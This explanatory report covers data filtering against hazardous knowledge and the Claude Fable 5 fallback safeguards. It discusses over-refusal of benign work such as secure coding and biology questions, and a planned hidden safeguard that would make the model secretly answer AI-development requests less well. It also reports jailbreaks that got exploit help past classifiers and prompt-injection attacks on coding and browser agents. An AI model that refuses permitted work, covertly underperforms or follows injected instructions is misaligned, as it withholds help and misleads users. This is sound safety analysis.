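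In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one. It also made training on general subjects about 5% to 6% less efficient. When they retrained the models on biology, the masked and strictly filtered models each took 350 steps to recover, compared with 325 for the weakly filtered model.

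Masking therefore offered a better tradeoff between removing biology knowledge and keeping knowledge of related fields, but it was no harder to reverse than strict filtering. The test did not involve weapons knowledge, and it measured how well the models predicted text rather than what they could help someone do.

### Larger models and finer filters

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how these methods change with scale. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a document. Because small models have too little knowledge of weapons to test, the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related field to preserve.

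Filtering worked better as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, but did no worse in other subjects.

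The same study has the most direct evidence on refusals. The researchers trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with the most thorough token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Removing knowledge crudely can therefore make over-refusal worse.

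Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. Every 50 training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first three columns give the increase in prediction error on exam answers compared with an unfiltered model, and the last shows how much medical text it took to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's level.

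| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 |

Every method made the model somewhat worse at biology. Suppression was the most selective, raising the error in medicine about seven times as much as in biology, compared with about three times for either kind of filtering alone. It also made the medical knowledge 20 times harder to restore than document filtering did, but restoring it still took only 2 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

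Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The loss on viral proteins grew with model size, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Retraining on the missing sequences, which are mostly public, restored nearly all the lost ability for less than $80. They also cite a follow-up to the masking research by Roland and colleagues, *Modular pretraining enables access control* (2026), which reports the same trend with scale in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. All of these models are smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, so the trend may not continue at the size of leading commercial models.

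### Facts supplied in the prompt or found by search

A model can use information it never learned if a user pastes it into the prompt or the model finds it online. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract.

The researchers reply that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds little. Their test fits that argument, since they asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the abstract. The test doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine several difficult papers into a plan the user could not have made alone, which would be more dangerous.

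Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the models and supplied them with text. Circuit breaking also brings back the tradeoff with helpfulness, because it would presumably stop the models from helping a biologist with a paper on a restricted subject.

### Working out what the filter removed

Strong models might reconstruct the missing knowledge from harmless material. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents. They warn that filtering could become less effective again in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter missed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unresolved question.

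The protein experiments offer some evidence of partial recovery. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, it also improved on viral ones. The improvement closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

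Rathi and Radford reply that a model without the dangerous knowledge would have to reason at length to work it out, which would give a classifier more text in which to detect a harmful request. Filtering would then still be useful, but only alongside classifiers, which it might otherwise have allowed a developer to make less strict.

### The cost to legitimate experts

Filtering training data withholds knowledge from legitimate users as well as attackers. The published sample of keywords from *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", so the strictest filter would remove an article explaining how such vaccines produce those cells. One WMDP-Bio question is about which viral vectors deliver genes efficiently to both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene-therapy researchers need to know this, so a model that can't answer the question is less useful to them, even though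 its lower score counts as a gain in safety.

The tests of harmless knowledge can miss this loss. O'Brien and colleagues tested ordinary biology with high-school and college questions, and excluded virology because it overlapped too much with the test of hazardous knowledge. None of these experiments measured how well a filtered model helps working biologists. Filtered models may also give experts wrong answers without warning. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent but false medical advice, which could be worse for a user than a refusal.

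The usual reply is to give trusted users a more knowledgeable model. A developer could do this in several ways:

- **Keep two versions.** With selective gradient masking, one training run produces a full model and, once the developer deletes the reserved parameters, a restricted one.
- **Train the knowledge back in.** Rathi and Radford argue that this would be reasonably cheap for a developer. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added after pretraining may be less effective.
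- **Connect a database.** O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult restricted documents only when it is working for a trusted user, which turns its ability to use supplied facts into an advantage.

Each option depends on verified access, so experts whom the developer has not approved would still have only the restricted model. *Position* (2026), a critique of alignment methods, raises the broader concern that the same techniques can suppress any information a developer or government considers unwanted.

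### Use in commercial models

Most leading developers do some filtering, according to Rathi and Radford, but publish few details. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of its gpt-oss open-weight models and had hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the companies were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

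None of these disclosures shows a developer using filtering as the main protection against misuse in a leading commercial model, or loosening other safeguards because of filtering.

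## Claude Fable 5 and fallback to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has broad classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and at launch only vetted organisations that defend critical software could use it. Anthropic had offered an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, only to a similar group since April because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

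When Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a request, the user got a refusal. With Fable 5, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead. A legitimate user who triggers the classifier loses only the difference in quality between the two models, and an attacker gets no more than Opus 4.8 already offered. This fallback lets a developer block more requests because each false positive does less harm to the user, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

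### The path of a flagged request

Suppose a network administrator asks Fable 5 to write a tool that tests the company's servers for known weaknesses. The request is dual-use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes how the cybersecurity safeguard would handle it:

1. A probe on the model's activations screens the request, as it does all traffic.
2. If the probe flags the exchange, a separate language model reads it. The system combines the two verdicts, as in Constitutional Classifiers++.
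3. If the combined verdict is to block, Fable 5 does not answer.
4. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to Opus 4.8, and a notice tells the administrator which model replied.

Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so the administrator could still get a refusal. Anthropic also kept its older, narrower classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, which block a request outright.

When a request is refused, developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive by default only the refusal and a category that explains it. They can write code to retry the request on another model or switch on automatic fallback, but those who do neither get no answer.

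The classifier may trigger partway through a long task. Opus 4.8 then takes over and may finish the task, even if the remaining steps have nothing to do with security.

### A low average and a near-total block on biology

Anthropic reported at launch that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the rates for its earlier classifiers, which were measured per request. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could encounter fallback in almost every session despite the low overall rate. Anthropic acknowledged that these safeguards were too broad and said it accepted this to release the model sooner.

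Anthropic gave two reasons for expanding its blocks beyond a narrow set of questions about weapons. Well-resourced groups might want help with risky research, and the model had become much better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene-therapy companies need such predictions to design delivery viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

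In another exercise, six small teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general microbiologists outperformed all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the model can substitute for scarce expertise, which is Anthropic's greatest fear about the development of new weapons.

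Many of the resulting blocks are intended, so they don't count toward a false positive rate. Comparing Fable with Mythos includes them because it measures everything the safeguards take away.

### What the safeguards cost on benchmarks

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so any difference between their scores comes from the safeguards or from chance. Few developers publish such a clean comparison. The table shows Anthropic's scores for both, and for the Opus model it tested alongside them.

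| Test | Mythos | Fable | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (harder command-line work), version 5.1 of Fable and Mythos | 60.9% | 55.8% | 52.3% (Opus 5) |

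Fallback hardly lowers performance on the first three tests. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 keeps about 97% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it keeps only 30%. In 20.9% of the trials on that test, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, which handled the rest of the trial.

The loss is larger than expected from the fallback rate alone. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, so if the affected trials had been typical, fallback in a fifth of them would have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. The actual loss was 3.7 points. The classifiers may have flagged the tasks on which Mythos 5 had its biggest advantage, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when continuing work another model had begun. Chance could also account for part of the loss, since the test has only 89 tasks.

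The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed in September. The gap of 5.1 points is about twice its margin of error, so it is probably real. The older pair scored 42% and 45% on the same test, a gap of 3 points. The gap may have grown because Mythos improved, so that each fallback lost more performance, but the scores are not precise enough to confirm that.

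Anthropic's cybersecurity tests measure how well the safeguards prevent misuse. In ExploitBench, models try to build attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code. Mythos 5 reached 78% of the test's milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. On this evidence, the safeguards keep a 38-point advantage from attackers and lower performance for ordinary command-line users by about 4 points.

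Nobody in that test was trying to evade the classifiers. In a bug bounty programme, people who did try found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Anthropic also had another model try to draw Fable 5 into misuse in about 440 investigations. More than half of the conversations fell back to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 by itself.

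### Why ordinary tasks set off the classifiers

Anthropic designed the cybersecurity classifiers to cover offensive work broadly, including activities that defenders also carry out. They can therefore block tasks that have no connection to an attack. In ProgramBench, a model receives a finished program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic did not report a separate score for Fable 5 because the classifiers block this kind of task. The task resembles reverse engineering, which attackers use to look for flaws, but programmers also do this kind of work to replace old software.

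The training data probably contributed. Anthropic weighted it towards long tasks that a model does independently, since these make widespread abuse possible. Much legitimate command-line work has the same form, with many commands that inspect files, change permissions or test connections.

Long tasks, like long sessions, also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. In a trial of 50 steps, an independent 0.47% chance of fallback at each step would produce the rate seen on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Some Terminal-Bench tasks may have involved security, so some of the fallbacks may not have been mistakes.

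Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes even closer to the restricted subjects. Its 66 tasks include computational biology, which overlaps with the subjects the biology classifiers cover. They also include improving the performance of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and this may look like the AI development work that Anthropic also restricts.

### Independent evaluators

Outside testers could not repeat Anthropic's comparison because they had no access to Mythos 5. They had to decide whether to count an answer from Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's own. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the different choices they made.

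Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still ranked first with the Opus answers included. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took part. These were different tasks, so the gap does not directly measure how much fallback lowered performance.

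Vals AI, another testing company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score dropped to 55.56% and the ranking to 94th. About 40% of the correct answers had therefore come from Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported 94.1% for Mythos 5 on the same questions. Vals AI and Anthropic may have run the test differently, but the safeguards seem to have lowered the score by about 1 point with fallback and nearly 40 points without it.

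For that exam, fallback almost eliminated the loss of helpfulness from a very broad classifier, because Opus 4.8 could already answer most of the questions. Biologists whose research requests fall back lose more. On the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a biology test, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. In blind comparisons of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos over those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

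Evaluators also complained that they could not easily tell which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to sort the results by model.

As another safeguard, Anthropic stores all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its reasoning test secret so that developers cannot train on the questions, declined to run its verified evaluation under those terms.

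### The hidden safeguards on AI development

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping to build other leading AI models. Anthropic said it was concerned that the model could speed up competitors whose systems posed similar dangers but had weaker protections. This safeguard differs from the usual misuse safeguard because a rival developer may not intend any harm. It also serves Anthropic's commercial interests.

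*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the system card's original description, which said that Fable 5 would keep answering requests about subjects such as large-scale training systems or chip design, but less effectively and without the user knowing. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, or using a small set of extra trained parameters. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, but Anthropic replaced them before launch.

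Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It still drew a much stronger reaction than the visible biology block, which affected far more people. Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its search models. If Fable 5 gave bad advice on that work, Ready could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or the safeguard had taken effect. Ready argues that ordinary companies now use methods that only AI laboratories used a few years ago, so many of them have reason to wonder whether the safeguard is affecting their work too.

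Other critics objected to the policy itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own AI research while limiting everyone else, which would increase its power over them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the episode strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

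Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained why it had first made the safeguard invisible. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly" and produce very few false positives.

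The reasoning is plausible. An attacker who sees a block knows right away that the attempt failed and can reword the request until it gets through. To catch the rewordings, the developer has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. If the attacker can't tell that the safeguard has acted, the developer can keep the range narrow. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the visible version. The 0.03% figure can't show how much precision Anthropic gave up, because it is an estimate and applies only to the hidden version.

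The claim also leaves out the harm to users who are never flagged. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, agrees that a hidden safeguard can be narrower but calls the decision a serious mistake. Anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning may suspect interference, so the safeguard creates distrust among many more users than it affects directly. Mowshowitz would prefer a visible fallback even if it affected ten times as many requests, which would be about 0.3% of traffic at Anthropic's estimated rate.

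Anthropic's change did not satisfy everyone. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted the company to drop this category of restriction altogether.

### Evidence of lost business

Published accounts of the backlash contain no evidence that Anthropic lost customers or revenue because of Fable 5's safeguards. Goldman quotes researchers and developers who objected, but none who says they cancelled a contract. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch" but called the model a major advance.

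Any loss would be hard to detect from outside. Anthropic expected so much demand that it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough capacity to keep it there. It then withdrew both models for a time after a jailbreak prompted US export controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). A customer who left in June could have left because the model was unavailable. Fallback may also have limited any losses, because a user whose request triggers it still gets an answer from an Anthropic model.

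### The weaker model as the real alternative

Mowshowitz argues that many complaints make the wrong comparison. Anthropic was never going to release Mythos 5 to the public without safeguards, so the alternative to falling back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of sessions was using Opus 4.8 in all of them. Anyone who preferred Opus 4.8 could still use it on the same terms as before.

The argument is easy to state in symbols. If Fable 5's own answers are worth *F* to a user, Opus 4.8's are worth *O*, and a share *f* of requests falls back, the user gets an average value of

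(1 − *f*) × *F* + *f* × *O*.

As long as *F* is greater than *O*, this is never less than *O*, however broad the classifiers are. A programmer with a low *f* gains a great deal, while a biologist with an *f* close to 1 gains almost nothing but can keep using Opus 4.8, which is faster and cheaper. Even a very imprecise classifier leaves people no worse off than before the launch, provided that fallback is visible and works smoothly.

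The critics have a stronger case where those conditions fail. Under the hidden safeguard, users could not choose Opus 4.8 because they did not know they needed it, and the weakened answer might have been worse than Opus's. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics about this. The calculation also doesn't apply to developers who received a refusal because they had not set up fallback.

The comparison also assumes that the classifiers had to be as broad as they were. Anthropic chose to launch early with safeguards that it considered too strict, and two months later it cut the biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin reported. If Anthropic had waited to develop better classifiers, biologists would have lost nothing at first and had a more useful model later, but programmers would have gone without Fable 5 in the meantime. Launching early was therefore reasonable for users as a whole, but it made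 the safeguards look worse because people judged Fable 5 against the Mythos scores that Anthropic published beside it.

Howard's objection about power also applies even if each user benefits, because the public may be better off than before and still fall further behind the company and its selected partners, who have the stronger model without the same restrictions.

### Prompt injection through the fallback model

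The formula accounts only for answers from Opus 4.8 being less useful than Fable's. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 found that answers from Opus 4.8 can also be less secure. The tests involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. If the agent follows the instruction, it may leak the user's files or damage their system.

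Fable 5.1 falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and to the newer Opus 5 for biology and AI development. Anthropic ran the tests with fallback on and separated attacks that succeeded through a fallback model from those that succeeded against Fable 5.1. The tests did not include Anthropic's additional defences against prompt injection.

| Test | Share that fell back | Successful attacks through fallback | Successful attacks on Fable 5.1 itself |
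|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older automated attacker | 95% | All | None in 369 requests |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | About 64% | All | None in 2,826 requests |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 | 8 |
| Desktop computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks | 23% | 1 in 1,653 trials | 4 in 5,471 trials |

Coding produced the worst results. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts overall, although it never succeeded when Fable 5.1 answered directly. Fable 5.1 answered roughly a third of the attempts directly, so the success rate must have been close to 90% when the weaker model answered. In the browser test, about 12% of attempts that fell back to the weaker model succeeded, compared with less than 1% of the others.

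These differences do not prove that switching models caused every failure. The classifiers determined which requests fell back, and those requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks. The attackers had also developed their methods against earlier Claude models, which probably gave them an advantage against Opus 4.8. Fallback made no measurable difference on the last test in the table, which the security company Gray Swan built from attacks in public competitions.

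Still, the coding results weaken the argument that a Fable user is never worse off. By September, the alternatives included Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were both cheaper than Fable 5.1 and resisted the older attacker better in the coding test, even though Fable 5.1 had its fallback. With all three models using extended reasoning, that attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, 2.68% against Opus 5 and 0.3% against Sonnet 5. The models ranked differently against the stronger attacker, which succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5.

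Other defences can reduce the problem. When Anthropic added probes that look for hidden instructions, the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80%, the lowest of any model in the test. In the browser test, those probes and a check on the agent's actions together stopped every attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another.

Fallback also slightly weakened protection against misuse. In about 720 simulated investigations, Opus models sometimes answered requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic considers the effect minor because the weaker models are less able to give dangerous help, and many of the answers provided only slight assistance. Refusing would have prevented that assistance but left legitimate users with no answer.

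## Narrowing Fable's biology and cybersecurity classifiers

Fallback makes each mistaken block less disruptive but doesn't reduce the number of blocks. In July 2026, Anthropic made Fable's classifiers stricter. It then reported 85% fewer blocks in biology with a change in August, about 60% fewer in cybersecurity with a change in September, and 55% fewer with a new version of the model in November. The best evidence that the safeguards still caught as much misuse is for the September change.

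### The tighter classifier of July

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its release. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it suspended the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

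That figure measures recall on one technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier stops other attacks. The change may also have prevented little harm, because Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

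Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The developer paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that users thought the returning model had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm then found that the model had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

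The July change therefore gave up some helpfulness for a small gain in misuse prevention. But Anthropic developed the classifier with the government during the suspension. If the government would not have lifted the controls without the classifier, users would otherwise have had no access to Fable 5.

### Four policy tiers and a safety margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the policy behind its cybersecurity classifiers, which sorts requests into four tiers.

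| Tier | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
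| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow |

Penetration testers try to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Blocking their requests is intended, because an intruder may send the same ones. Blocking a programmer who is debugging an app is a false positive. Blocks on low-risk dual-use requests are harder to classify, because Anthropic would prefer to allow many of the requests it deliberately blocks.

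Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful requests normally score at least 60. A threshold of 60 would normally catch them all. The developer could add a margin by lowering the threshold to 40, but this would also block many requests scoring between 40 and 60 that are probably benign.

Suppose a jailbreak lowers every score by 15 points. A harmful request that would have scored 60 now scores 45, so the classifier with the lower threshold still blocks it, but one with a threshold of 60 would not. With the lower threshold, the jailbreak unblocks only requests that would have scored between 40 and 55, which are probably benign. Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June, including Amazon's, were minor in this sense.

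Both thresholds catch every harmful request when nobody is attacking the classifier, so an ordinary recall test would score them the same. A developer can therefore shrink the safety margin and report fewer false positives with unchanged recall, even though the model has become easier to jailbreak. Detecting this requires a test in which someone tries to bypass the safeguards.

Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier Claude model. SC Media reported security specialist Matt Suiche's claim that even asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that it would not even read a blog post loosely related to security. Blocking secure coding was a mistake under Anthropic's own policy, which places it in the benign tier.

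### The biology update of August

Fable 5 launched with a near-total block on biology. According to Constantin, some users found that a benign question could trigger the block and stop a session partway through a task.

On 7 August, Anthropic released a more precise biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work:

1. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing benign uses in detail.
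2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic updated the training data to match the new constitution and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research.

There was good reason to expect this to improve accuracy, since adding examples of permitted content had made the original Constitutional Classifiers more robust.

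Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. It expected the largest effect on everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and said doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks.

The classifier still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a fallback model, so Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The fallback was now Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the Opus 4.8 used in June, so researchers probably got better answers than before.

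Anthropic's examples show why better training data would not be enough to help these researchers. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone with a harmful purpose could ask for the same laboratory help and describe it as drug development.

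### What the 85% counts

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch page for the next version, says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions use Fable 5's launch safeguards as the baseline, but they could refer to very different numbers of blocks.

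Suppose the launch classifier caused 1,000 biology fallbacks in a week, 600 on elementary questions and 400 on research. If only the elementary ones fell by 85%, 90 of them would remain along with all 400 research fallbacks, so the total would fall by 51%, to 490. An 85% drop in the total would leave only 150 fallbacks, so the two descriptions agree only if research caused at most 150 of the original 1,000, or if the update also let through some research requests.

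An 85% fall in biology fallbacks reduces a product's total fallbacks by less than 85% if some have other causes. If those other fallbacks do not change, the total falls by 42.5% in a chat app where biology causes half of all fallbacks. In a programming tool where biology causes one in 20, the total falls by about 4%, and most users would not notice.

Anthropic attributes the improvement to the classifier getting better at separating benign requests from dual-use ones. Its diagram of the update also shows a smaller safety margin, with the boundary closer to the dual-use requests. These explanations are compatible, since a more accurate classifier needs a smaller margin. The new constitution may also have allowed some requests that the old one prohibited, which would be a change of policy.

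The announcement gives no recall figures from before or after the update, so readers cannot work out how much each change contributed. The claim that the classifier still "generally" triggers is weak, because it would be true even if recall had fallen from 99% to 97%, which would triple the number of missed requests.

### Vulnerability discovery in source code

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the biology safeguards but changed the cybersecurity policy to let anyone use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic treats the two differently because defenders usually have a program's source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

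Suppose a volunteer who maintains a free software library asks Fable to check its code. In July, the classifiers might have blocked the request, either because the check could reveal flaws that other models would miss or because the request fell within the safety margin. Under the September policy, Fable 5.1 should answer. This change helps the volunteer without requiring a more accurate classifier.

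Attackers can benefit too, because anyone can paste a free library's public code into the same request. Anthropic accepts this risk because it argues that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same information. It points out that security specialists have long held this view about finding and disclosing flaws, and that the US government shares it. Fable 5.1 still blocks requests to turn a flaw into a working attack, and it sends penetration testing requests to an Opus model.

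The argument is weaker when maintainers are slow to fix their code, since a model can find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them. It also depends on attackers struggling with the steps that remain blocked.

### What the 60% measures

Anthropic also uses the 60% figure for two different measures. The launch page says that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and later that users of the programming tool Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. The second measure is broader because interventions also include intended blocks.

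The distinction matters because Anthropic attributes part of the fall to the new policy on vulnerability discovery. The new policy allows some searches that the old one barred, which reduces interventions. It reduces false positives only if Anthropic counts the earlier blocks of those searches as errors under the new policy.

Suppose that the old classifier intervened 100 times and the new one 40 times in the same sessions. If 60 of the original interventions were on searches that the new policy allows, the policy change explains the entire fall. If only 20 were, the other 80 must have fallen to 40, which would require a more accurate classifier or a smaller safety margin. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed to the fall.

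The baseline may also exaggerate the improvement. The launch page compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which probably means the stricter version introduced in July. If that version had raised interventions from 100 to 125, a 60% fall would bring them to 50, which is a 50% fall from the June level. Some of the September improvement may therefore have only reversed the July tightening. But the update did more than undo the July change, because Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic's system card.

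Customers notice interventions whether or not the policy calls for them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. This is some evidence that Anthropic was losing business because of the safeguards, although a routing company benefits when customers use several models.

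### Tests on defensive work

Anthropic's system card includes two tests that help separate policy from accuracy. In one, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, which involved tasks such as writing secure code, repairing known flaws and responding to attacks. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but still more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

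The policy already classed this work as benign in July, so these blocks were false positives under both versions. The test is therefore better evidence of improvement than the 60% figure. The change in policy may still have contributed indirectly. When the classifier had to block searches for flaws in source code, a request to repair a flaw closely resembled a forbidden request. Once Anthropic allowed those searches, repair requests looked less like anything still forbidden, so the classifier could allow them with less risk. Anthropic credits the revised policy with helping to reduce these false positives.

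The other test used traffic about finding vulnerabilities. On source code, Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive requests than Fable 5 and about as many as Opus 5. That mainly reflects the policy change, because the older safeguards were supposed to block some of these searches. The classifiers should still block requests to find vulnerabilities in binaries, and Anthropic notes that Sonnet 5's safeguards missed some of these. Anthropic drew the sample from traffic its monitoring probes picked up, so any searches the probes overlooked were probably missing from the test.

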